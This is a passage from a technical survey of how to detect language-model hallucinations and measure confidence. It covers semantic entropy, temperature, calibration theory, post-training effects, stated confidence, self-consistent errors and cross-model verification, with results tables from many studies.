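An entailment model's mistakes can lower or raise the entropy. If it wrongly merges the two 1930 answers with the seven 1932 answers, the split becomes 9 and 1, and the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.33. If it wrongly divides the seven into four that give a full date and three that give only the year, the entropy rises to 1.28.

Both mistakes occurred in the 2024 study. The system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames, though only "brain" is right. In another case, it separated answers with a specific date from answers with just the year, which made a consistent model look uncertain. The entailment test worked as designed in the second case, because a year does not entail a date.

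The order of the answers can also affect how they are grouped. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) describes a version that compares each new answer only with the first member of a group. Suppose the entailment model matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If B comes first, all three end up in one group, but if A comes first, C ends up alone.

For very short answers, entailment may be a worse test of agreement than text matching. *Anchor and Check* normally treats two answers as the same only if their text matches after minor clean-up. Using a small entailment model instead lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 0.011 to 0.026 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Of 200 checked pairs that the model had merged, 8% were clearly merged in error. A stronger entailment model might have done better.

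Other researchers group answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) does this to avoid testing pairs of answers for entailment. But two sentences that differ only in a digit can have nearly identical embeddings, even when that digit determines whether the answer is correct.

### What temperature does

Temperature changes how often the samples disagree, so it changes the score even though the model's knowledge stays the same. Suppose a model must answer with one token and gives three candidates probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, ten samples will all agree about 3% of the time. At 0.5, the top candidate's probability rises to 0.91 and the samples will all agree about 38% of the time. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*,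 warn that too much variety inflates the entropy and too little hides real inconsistency. *HACK* (2025) reports the second problem in Mistral models, which produced more errors with low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

The effect on ranking can be much smaller, because temperature moves the scores of right and wrong answers together. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) gives these AUROCs for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA:

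| Temperature | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.816 | 0.842 |
| 0.8 | 0.826 | 0.862 |
| 1.0 | 0.821 | 0.874 |

SelfCheckGPT does better at every temperature here, although McCabe and colleagues say that other methods consistently outperformed it in earlier work. This result comes from one small model on one dataset, but it suggests the older method is still worth including in comparisons.

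Temperature mattered more in *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), and the better setting depended on the kind of question. The researchers trained classifiers that combine agreement with token probabilities. On the ambiguous questions of AmbigQA, average AUROC fell from 0.700 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.461 at 1.2. On HotpotQA, it rose from 0.634 to 0.706 between the same temperatures.

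The version that uses sequence probabilities can also weight samples with probabilities from a different distribution than the one they were drawn from. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* points out that inference software usually reports probabilities for a temperature of 1, even when it samples at another temperature. The discrete version avoids this mismatch.

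### Answer instability

When the answer is a number or a letter, software can compare answers without judging their meaning. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) sample five responses at a temperature of 0.7, extract the final answer from each, and compute the entropy of those answers, which they call answer instability. They judge the most common answer. Five answers can split in only seven ways, so the score has seven possible values, from 0 when all agree, through 0.50 for a split of four to one, to 1.61 when all differ.

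The test used 130 prompts: 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and 30 instructions with a strict format, such as listing three colours as a JSON array. The AUROC was 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.793 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.750 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.643 for GPT-4o. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o is wide, from 0.514 to 0.768, because the model made so few errors.

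These figures overstate how well instability predicts factual errors. The AUROC was 0.963 for format instructions but only 0.680 for mathematics and 0.656 for multiple choice. On the format tasks, the "answer" the software extracts is whether the response obeyed the instruction, which is also the test of correctness. The score therefore depends on information that would not be available for a factual question.

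Arana and colleagues' version of semantic entropy groups answers by exact match, so it is nearly the same as the exact-match measure they compare it with. Its failure to do better is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that grouping by meaning adds nothing on structured tasks. The results from *Anchor and Check* are better evidence that exact matching is enough for short answers.

### Very small models and newer ones

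Semantic entropy can fail badly on very small models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four open models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, with five samples per question. Correct responses tended to have higher semantic entropy than wrong ones. A simpler measure of how many claims the samples shared had an AUROC of 0.638. Error rates differed up to 37-fold between the three subject areas, so some of the reversal may come from pooling very different questions.

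Samples from stronger models often agree even when they are wrong. Pawar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, with ten samples for most questions. They grouped answers by embedding similarity, with a cut-off for each dataset. The share of wrongly answered questions for which all the samples fell into one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on summaries of invented financial documents. Semantic entropy is zero when all the samples fall into one group.

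The table gives AUROCs for GPT-5.4. The second score uses the same embedding similarities as semantic entropy but without a cut-off, so small differences still count. The third measures how much the model's average token log-probability varies from one sample to the next, regardless of what the samples mean.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Similarity without a cut-off | Variation in token probability |
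|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Long questions on regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Semantic entropy is close to guessing on four of the seven datasets. For the summaries and the cheques, much of the problem comes from how the answers are grouped, because removing the cut-off raises the AUROC by more than 0.25 with the same samples. Removing it helps much less on the finance and law questions and on SQuAD, which suggests that the answers really did agree. McCabe and colleagues' correction for unseen meanings doesn't solve this problem. When all ten samples fall into one group, their ecological formula gives 1 × 10 / (10 − 0), or one meaning,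 and on GPT-5.4 the correction never changed the AUROC by more than 0.025.

Most of these datasets have about 200 questions and the one on regulatory filings has only 30, so the exact order of the methods is uncertain. The AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.85 for Llama-2-7B are not a reliable guide to newer models. Token probabilities identified only some of the errors that agreement missed. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers in a single group had lower token uncertainty than the typical right answer.

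## Why probability should track truth, and what post-training changes

GPT-5.4's sampled answers often agreed on something false, so low entropy can't guarantee accuracy unless the model's probabilities are also calibrated. Training on ordinary text pushes a model somewhat toward calibration, but the post-training that turns it into an assistant often undoes part of that effect.

### What low entropy implies about accuracy

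Take one question, and add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each possible answer. Call the largest total p_max. Entropy in bits is the average of log₂(1/p) over the answers, weighted by their probabilities. No answer has a probability above p_max, so every term in this average is at least log₂(1/p_max), and so is the average itself. Rearranging gives

p_max ≥ 2^(−H)

An entropy of 0.5 bits means that the top answer has a probability of at least 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. For entropy in nats, the base is e instead of 2.

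The arithmetic so far describes only the model's probabilities, and calibration connects them to truth. If a model is calibrated, its expected accuracy over a set of questions equals its average top probability. A calibrated model with an entropy of 0.5 bits on every question should therefore get at least 71% of them right.

The bound is conservative. If a single question has an entropy of 0.5 bits, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.89, with the other 0.11 on one rival answer in the lowest case. Accuracy can be lower if 0.5 bits is only the average over many questions. For example, a model that gives one answer all the probability on half the questions, and splits it equally between two answers on the rest, has an average entropy of 0.5 bits and an expected accuracy of 75%.

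Without calibration, low entropy does not imply that an answer is likely to be true. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 0.01. The entropy is 0.08 bits and the bound is 0.95, but the answer is wrong. A calibrated model is wrong on about one in a hundred of the questions where it is this confident, while an uncalibrated model could be wrong on all of them with the same entropy.

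The bound also requires the true entropy over meanings, which researchers can only estimate. McCabe and colleagues found that estimates from ten samples are usually too low, which makes the accuracy the bound guarantees too high.

### Why a base model should be calibrated

A base model learns by predicting text. Its loss on a piece of text is −log p, where p is the probability it gave that text, and training reduces the average loss. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that this training should calibrate a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers, even though the loss depends only on tokens. They define confidence as the total probability of all answers that share the most likely meaning.

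Suppose a base model is 70% confident in its top answers to a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every wording of the top answer by 6/7, and of everything else by 4/3, would lower the top answer's total from 0.7 to 0.6 and raise the rest from 0.3 to 0.4. The loss would rise by log(7/6), or 0.154, on the 60% of questions where the top answer is right and fall by log(4/3), or 0.288, on the other 40%, for an average decrease of 0.023. A well-trained model shouldn't have such an easy improvement left, so it shouldn't be miscalibrated in this way.

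The full argument has three steps, and Nakkiran and colleagues have a complete proof of only one:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated in meaning exactly when no reweighting of this kind would lower its loss. | Proved, including a version for models that are only roughly calibrated |
| Training on text leaves no improvement that the model could easily have learned. | Conjectured, with a proof of a weaker result |
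| The reweighting is easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. | Partly proved: a small circuit can compute the reweighting, but this doesn't show that training finds it |

The last step is needed because a model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to change the probability of the response's first token, before the answer has appeared. This requires some internal estimate of how likely the model is to end up saying Paris, but no information about whether Paris is right.

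The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. The loss rewards a model for matching what people write, so its probabilities can track truth only where the text does. Nakkiran and colleagues say that TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, falls outside the theory for this reason.

### The test on base models and assistants

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models with about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They tested base models and assistants on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and difficult factual questions (SimpleQA). Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning.

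For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group matched the reference answer.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. A small model that knows little can still be calibrated if it is usually unsure and its answers are usually wrong.

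Many of the assistants were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained further on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the responses people prefer. The theory predicts this pattern, because training on example answers normally uses the same loss as training on text, while preference training uses a different loss that the proof doesn't cover.

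Reasoning also made models poorly calibrated in mathematics, even base models, which it sometimes made underconfident. Suppose that 30 of 50 samples on a GSM8K question reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The model's confidence in its most common answer is 60%, and that answer is right. If this happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100% while confidence stays well below it. Assistants that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on harder mathematics.

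The theory's explanation is that a model can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. To test this, the researchers gave Qwen2.5 base models a small add-on network and trained it to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. Where the add-on predicted poorly, the model also tended to be poorly calibrated. This supports the proposed explanation, though only for one model family on one dataset.

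### Why calibrated models still make errors

Calibration doesn't prevent errors. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that it even requires some. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule could predict. In their simplified setting, the training documents contain no falsehoods and at most one such fact each, and the model writes without a prompt. With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets, the share of its output that is false is at least

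M − C − 300F/E − 7/√n

where:

- M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training documents, divided by the number of documents n.
- C is the model's miscalibration.
- F is the number of true facts of this kind, and E is the number of plausible falsehoods.

Suppose there are a million documents, 20% of them contain a fact that appears nowhere else, C is 0.02, and there are 100,000 falsehoods for every truth. The bound is 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 0.17, so at least 17% of the model's statements would be false.

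Facts that appear only once in the training documents can be used to estimate how much those documents have missed. If 20% of a sample consists of facts seen only once, the chance that the next document contains a fact not in the sample is also about 20%. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements roughly the total probability that unseen facts have in real text. But nothing in the training data separates the unseen facts from the falsehoods, and the falsehoods are far more numerous, so almost all of this probability goes to falsehoods. The proof assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others.

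Kalai and Vempala's definition of "calibrated" compares how often a model generates pieces of information with how often they occur in real text, whereas the usual definition compares confidence with the share of right answers. Their result gives no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes in arithmetic or on facts that appear many times in its training data, though a model may make these mistakes for other reasons.

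Entropy can still be a good warning sign under the theorem. A calibrated model that knows nothing about someone's birthday would spread its probability over 365 dates. Almost any date it gives would be wrong, but the entropy would be 8.5 bits, close to the maximum. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, so asking repeatedly would have exposed the errors.

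Kalai and colleagues extend the earlier theorem to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They do this by comparing writing with a sorting task. Take a collection in which half the statements are valid and half are random plausible errors, and use the model to sort them, accepting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. If the model missorts a share m of the collection, then its own error rate when writing is at least

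2m − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible errors and δ is a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays that the model has never seen, sorting is guesswork, so m is close to one half and the error rate is close to 100%. Kalai and colleagues also give a reason to expect a small δ after training on text. It equals the slope of the loss as one scales the accepted statements' probabilities up or down, so if δ isn't zero, a simple rescaling would reduce the loss. This is the same kind of argument that Nakkiran and colleagues make.

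### Abstention, and why grading discourages it

The bound on errors doesn't make errors inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never makes an error, but by their definition it is badly calibrated, because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than that phrase appears in the text it learned from. It can still be calibrated in the sense that matters to a user, since it gives its answers with full confidence and they are all right. The theorem therefore allows a model to have both accurate answers and useful confidence scores.

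Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training because most tests reward guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", even an answer with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but may still score such a response below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

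"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question, then giving one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so abstaining is better. Answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

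A similar calculation shows why training on rewards can destroy calibration even if the model always answers. Suppose the evidence favours one answer over another by 60 to 40. The text-prediction loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose instead that training rewards right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, its average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. Taken to its limit, this training produces a model that always gives the first answer, so its entropy is zero even though it is right only 60% of the time.

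The same training would also reduce entropy to zero on a question with 90 to 10 odds. Entropy would then be the same for both questions, so ranking would suffer along with calibration. Real training stops well short of this limit, and how far it goes is an empirical question.

### What post-training does to token probabilities

OpenAI's results for GPT-4 are an early example of calibration getting worse after post-training. On a multiple-choice exam, the model's answer probabilities were close to its accuracy before reinforcement learning and much further from it afterwards (charts reprinted in Kalai and Vempala).

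Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change in six open models, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They computed confidence in each of the four options in several ways. One was the probability of the option's letter. Another, called P(True), shows the model an option, asks whether it is correct, and takes the probability of the token "true". They also asked for a percentage in words. These are the expected calibration errors for the base models and for the assistants in their normal chat format:

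| Model | Letter, base | Letter, assistant | P(True), base | P(True), assistant | Stated, base | Stated, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
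| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

After post-training, calibration was worse in every model on every measure, although accuracy rose by about five percentage points on average. For letter probabilities, most of the increase in calibration error came from the training itself. The average error rose by 0.131 when the researchers prompted the assistants like base models, and by another 0.027 when they added the chat format.

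The letter probabilities have an advantage in this comparison. They must add up to 100% over the four options, so they average 25%, the same as the share of options that are correct. The other scores rate each option separately, so a model can rate all four at 80%. P(True) and stated confidence can be compared fairly because neither has this advantage, and stated confidence had the larger error in all six assistants.

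The method of post-training seems to matter as much as whether a model has post-training at all. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares training on example answers with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. It reports that GRPO improved accuracy more but left the models overconfident, while training on examples gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data. The paper attributes this overconfidence to the sampled responses, nearly all of which already gave their final decision a high probability. GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples, so there were almost no examples of suitable doubt to reinforce.

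*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through GRPO training and tested it on competition mathematics. The model's average confidence rose during training, and its calibration error increased from 0.312 to 0.362.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found a less tidy pattern in models that reason before answering. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and used agreement as the measure of confidence:

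| Model | Training in reasoning | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Examples, then rewards | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Rewards only | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-14B | Examples only | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Examples only | 0.112 | 0.127 |

Training on examples alone made calibration worse here, and the model that went through both stages became better calibrated. This does not clearly contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, because their theory doesn't predict calibration for models that reason before answering. It does show that training on examples doesn't always preserve calibration. But the evidence is thin, because Yao and colleagues compared finished models that differ in many ways besides the training route, and only one of them went through both stages.

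They also report that a probe of the models' hidden states recovers less information about correctness after one-stage training. That result needs checking, because nine of the ten probe accuracies they list are identical to the same models' TriviaQA accuracies.

Post-training can improve calibration when it is designed to. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests CalibSFT, a method that trains reasoning models to state their confidence more accurately. The training also improved calibration when confidence was measured by agreement among samples. The calibration error of that measure fell from 0.176 to 0.097 on familiar kinds of questions and from 0.305 to 0.182 on unfamiliar ones.

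### Stated confidence compared with token probabilities

Stated confidence is available from any model that follows instructions, so most results on closed models use it. Early results were encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022 and found that models had useful information about which questions they could answer correctly. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that assistants' stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling.

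Later studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better, partly because they used different prompts. Kim and Kang used Tian and colleagues' wording to ask for confidence. Averaged over their 20 combinations of model and dataset, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.433, compared with 0.308 for token probability under the prompt that produced the answer. Token probability also ranked these answers better, but its values were still hardly trustworthy, because their average was higher than the model's accuracy in all 20 combinations.

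Kim and Kang also replaced the model's answer with other answers and had the model fill in only the probability. Stated confidence barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one that another model had given to the same question. It also changed with how a correct answer was written. Stated confidence therefore partly reflects how reasonable an answer looks.

A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On average, the stated percentage was 18 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. When models rated their confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points after conversion to numbers. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the calibration error by 0.18 for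 percentages and 0.26 for words. This requires no training, but the benefit varies, and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model the reduction was only about 0.02 on both scales.

Another option is to use the token probabilities of the stated number. *On the Pitfalls* has the model begin a confidence value with "0." and takes the probability of each possible next digit. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55, or 0.79. Using only the most likely digit would ignore the 0.4 probability of a 5. With this score, CalibSFT raised the AUROC from 0.836 to 0.877 on familiar kinds of questions. The method needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with most leading closed models.

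### Confidence before and after reasoning

Working through a problem before stating its confidence gives a model more information to base that confidence on, but the reasoning may also make it confident in a mistake. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that closed and open models stated before and after answering. Confidence stated afterward was usually better calibrated and better at predicting which answers were right, though the gains were mostly modest. The largest gains were in mathematics, where solving a problem can reveal difficulties that the question alone does not.

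Working through a logic problem can make a model's confidence less reliable. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. After Claude had worked through the logic problems, its calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Because the AUROC fell too, rescaling the confidence scores could not repair the loss. On TriviaQA, calibration was better and confidence changed less, presumably because recalling a fact takes little reasoning.

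More reasoning did not steadily improve calibration in GPT-5 either. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the model at low, standard and high reasoning effort using the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), where lower is better. The score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then rose to 0.121 at high effort.

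### Stated confidence in the strongest models

In *ConfidenceBench*, 15 closed models each answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times. The questions test spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recall of exact words from books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367.

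A Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can score well partly by being right often. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173, or 0.143. It scored 0.103, and lower is better, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Some of that separation probably comes from the easily recognised questions about unknowable facts, on which models tended to state 25%.

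The same models look far worse calibrated on harder questions. Scale AI computes a calibration error from stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives February 2026 errors of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 46% of the questions correctly, and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 34% correctly. These errors are root-mean-square averages, which give extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. Mistakes in the answer key may also inflate them, since an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. Even so, the contrast with *ConfidenceBench* is too large to assume that calibration results from one set of questions hold for another.

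The developer's name doesn't reliably indicate how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy either. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on reading values from images of charts and tables and answering simple questions about them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were both right 97.1% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9% and Claude Fable 5's averaged 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.3% of the time, with an average confidence of 97.8%. The close match between GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence and its accuracy doesn't prove that its confidence is useful for finding errors.

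A model's stated probabilities can be far too high overall even if they rank problems in the right order. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After removing 13 that were already solved or badly formulated, they had it attempt the remaining 87. It settled nine (10.3%), with the solutions formalised in the proof checker Lean. Its average stated probability was 61.7%, which implied about 54 successes.

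These numbers describe the model's forecast of what it could do, not its confidence in an answer it has already given. The selection also encourages overconfidence, because a model that picks the problems it rates most solvable will tend to pick those it has overrated. Still, the AUROC was 0.714, although with only nine successes the standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could be much lower or higher. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of 75% or more (24%), and five of the other 70 (7%).

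## Confident errors and uncertain truths

A language model can give wrong answers with low entropy and right answers with high entropy. It may repeat an error every time because it learned something false, or because post-training concentrated its probabilities on one answer. It may also spread its probability widely because the question has several right answers.

### Errors that appear in every sample

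Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer self-consistent if a model repeats it, in meaning, every time they sample. They find these errors as follows:

1. Have the model answer each question by greedy decoding, and keep the wrong answers.
2. For each wrong answer, sample 15 more answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.5.
3. Compare the 16 answers in pairs with an entailment model. If they all have the same meaning, the error is self-consistent. If even one differs, it is inconsistent.

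A model can give the same wrong answer in every sample without being extremely confident in it. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 0.82 and the only alternative 0.18. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.95, and the chance that 15 samples all give that answer is then about one half.

Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine open models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama family (1 to 70 billion). They used questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a science dataset. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

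If this trend continues, repeated sampling will expose a shrinking share of errors. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, while a large model makes 60 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones. The large model is far more accurate, but repeated sampling can't expose 63% of its errors, compared with 25% of the small model's.

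Part of the reason may be that larger models have more concentrated probabilities. Ou, Liang and colleagues tested 21 uncertainty measures in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) and found that larger open models had lower uncertainty. Some errors that would be inconsistent in a small model may therefore be self-consistent in a large one, and these may offset the self-consistent errors that the large model corrects. Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause, but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

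They also tested how well existing scores detect each kind of error in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the models and the two datasets:

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
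| Hidden-state probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |

For semantic entropy, the individual AUROCs range from 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Some of this drop is inevitable because of how the researchers sorted the errors. When all the samples agree, semantic entropy is zero, so a right answer can tie with a self-consistent error but can't have lower entropy. If 90% of the right answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.45, because each tie counts as half a correct ranking. The two values above 0.5 are probably due to the entropy being calculated from ten samples, not the 15 used for sorting. The sorting also raises the AUROC on inconsistent errors, since it removes the errors on which all the samples agreed.

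The other results don't follow from sorting errors by whether the samples agree. Self-consistent errors don't become rarer as models grow, although the definition would allow it. A hidden-state probe also does worse on them, even though it examines a single answer and has no information about how many samples agreed. These errors therefore resemble correct answers more than other errors do, both inside the model and in its output.

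Even when all of a model's sampled answers to a question agree, the answer can be wrong, and how often this happens depends on the model and the questions. In *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers were wrong 44% of the time on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 25% of the time on TriviaQA. For ERNIE-21B-A3B, an open model from Baidu, the figures were 23% and 14%.

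Stronger models also make confident errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) analysed 265,000 samples on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and competition mathematics (AIME). Agreement among samples was a weak sign of correctness. It was most useful for mid-tier models, whose samples still often disagreed, and least reliable for an overconfident frontier model. This fits Pawar and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4.

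### Consulting a second model

Different models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure probably overstates how independent models' errors are, because Llama-3.1-70B is five times larger and may know more of the answers. Two equally strong models with similar training data could share many more errors.

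Tan and colleagues use these differences in a cross-model probe. They feed the question and the first model's answer into a second model, the verifier, and train a probe on the verifier's hidden states to predict whether the answer is wrong. They then combine its score with that of a probe on the first model:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe

The weight λ is the value between 0 and 1 that works best on a separate set of labelled answers. For self-consistent errors, the verifier raised the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83 when the probes were trained and tested on different datasets, and from 0.81 to 0.86 when they were trained and tested on the same one.

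The choice of verifier matters. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself had an AUROC of 0.825. These are the results with four verifiers:

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

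With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best weight on the first model's probe was zero. Much of the gain from a large verifier may therefore come from its greater knowledge. If so, it might be better to ask the large model the question directly. The small verifiers also helped, even though their probes did worse than the first model's, so a weaker second model can still add information.

The method requires labelled answers for training and access to the verifier's hidden states, but not repeated sampling. The verifier takes only text as input, so an open verifier could in principle check a closed model's answers, much as the separately trained judge in *Pinocchio* does.

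Comparing different models' answers doesn't require access to their hidden states. Suppose one model gives 1930 as a bridge's opening year in all ten samples, and another gives 1932 in all ten. Each model's semantic entropy is zero, but the entropy of the pooled answers is log 2, or 0.69 nats. At least one model must be wrong, though the score doesn't show which. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) pools answers this way and also takes a majority vote across models.

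In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) take the usual measure of disagreement among one model's samples and add a measure of how much less similar answers are between models than within each model. They tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. When a model's own samples agreed, so that the usual measure would miss an error, the models disagreed with one another more on wrong answers than on right ones.

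### Errors on questions a model can answer

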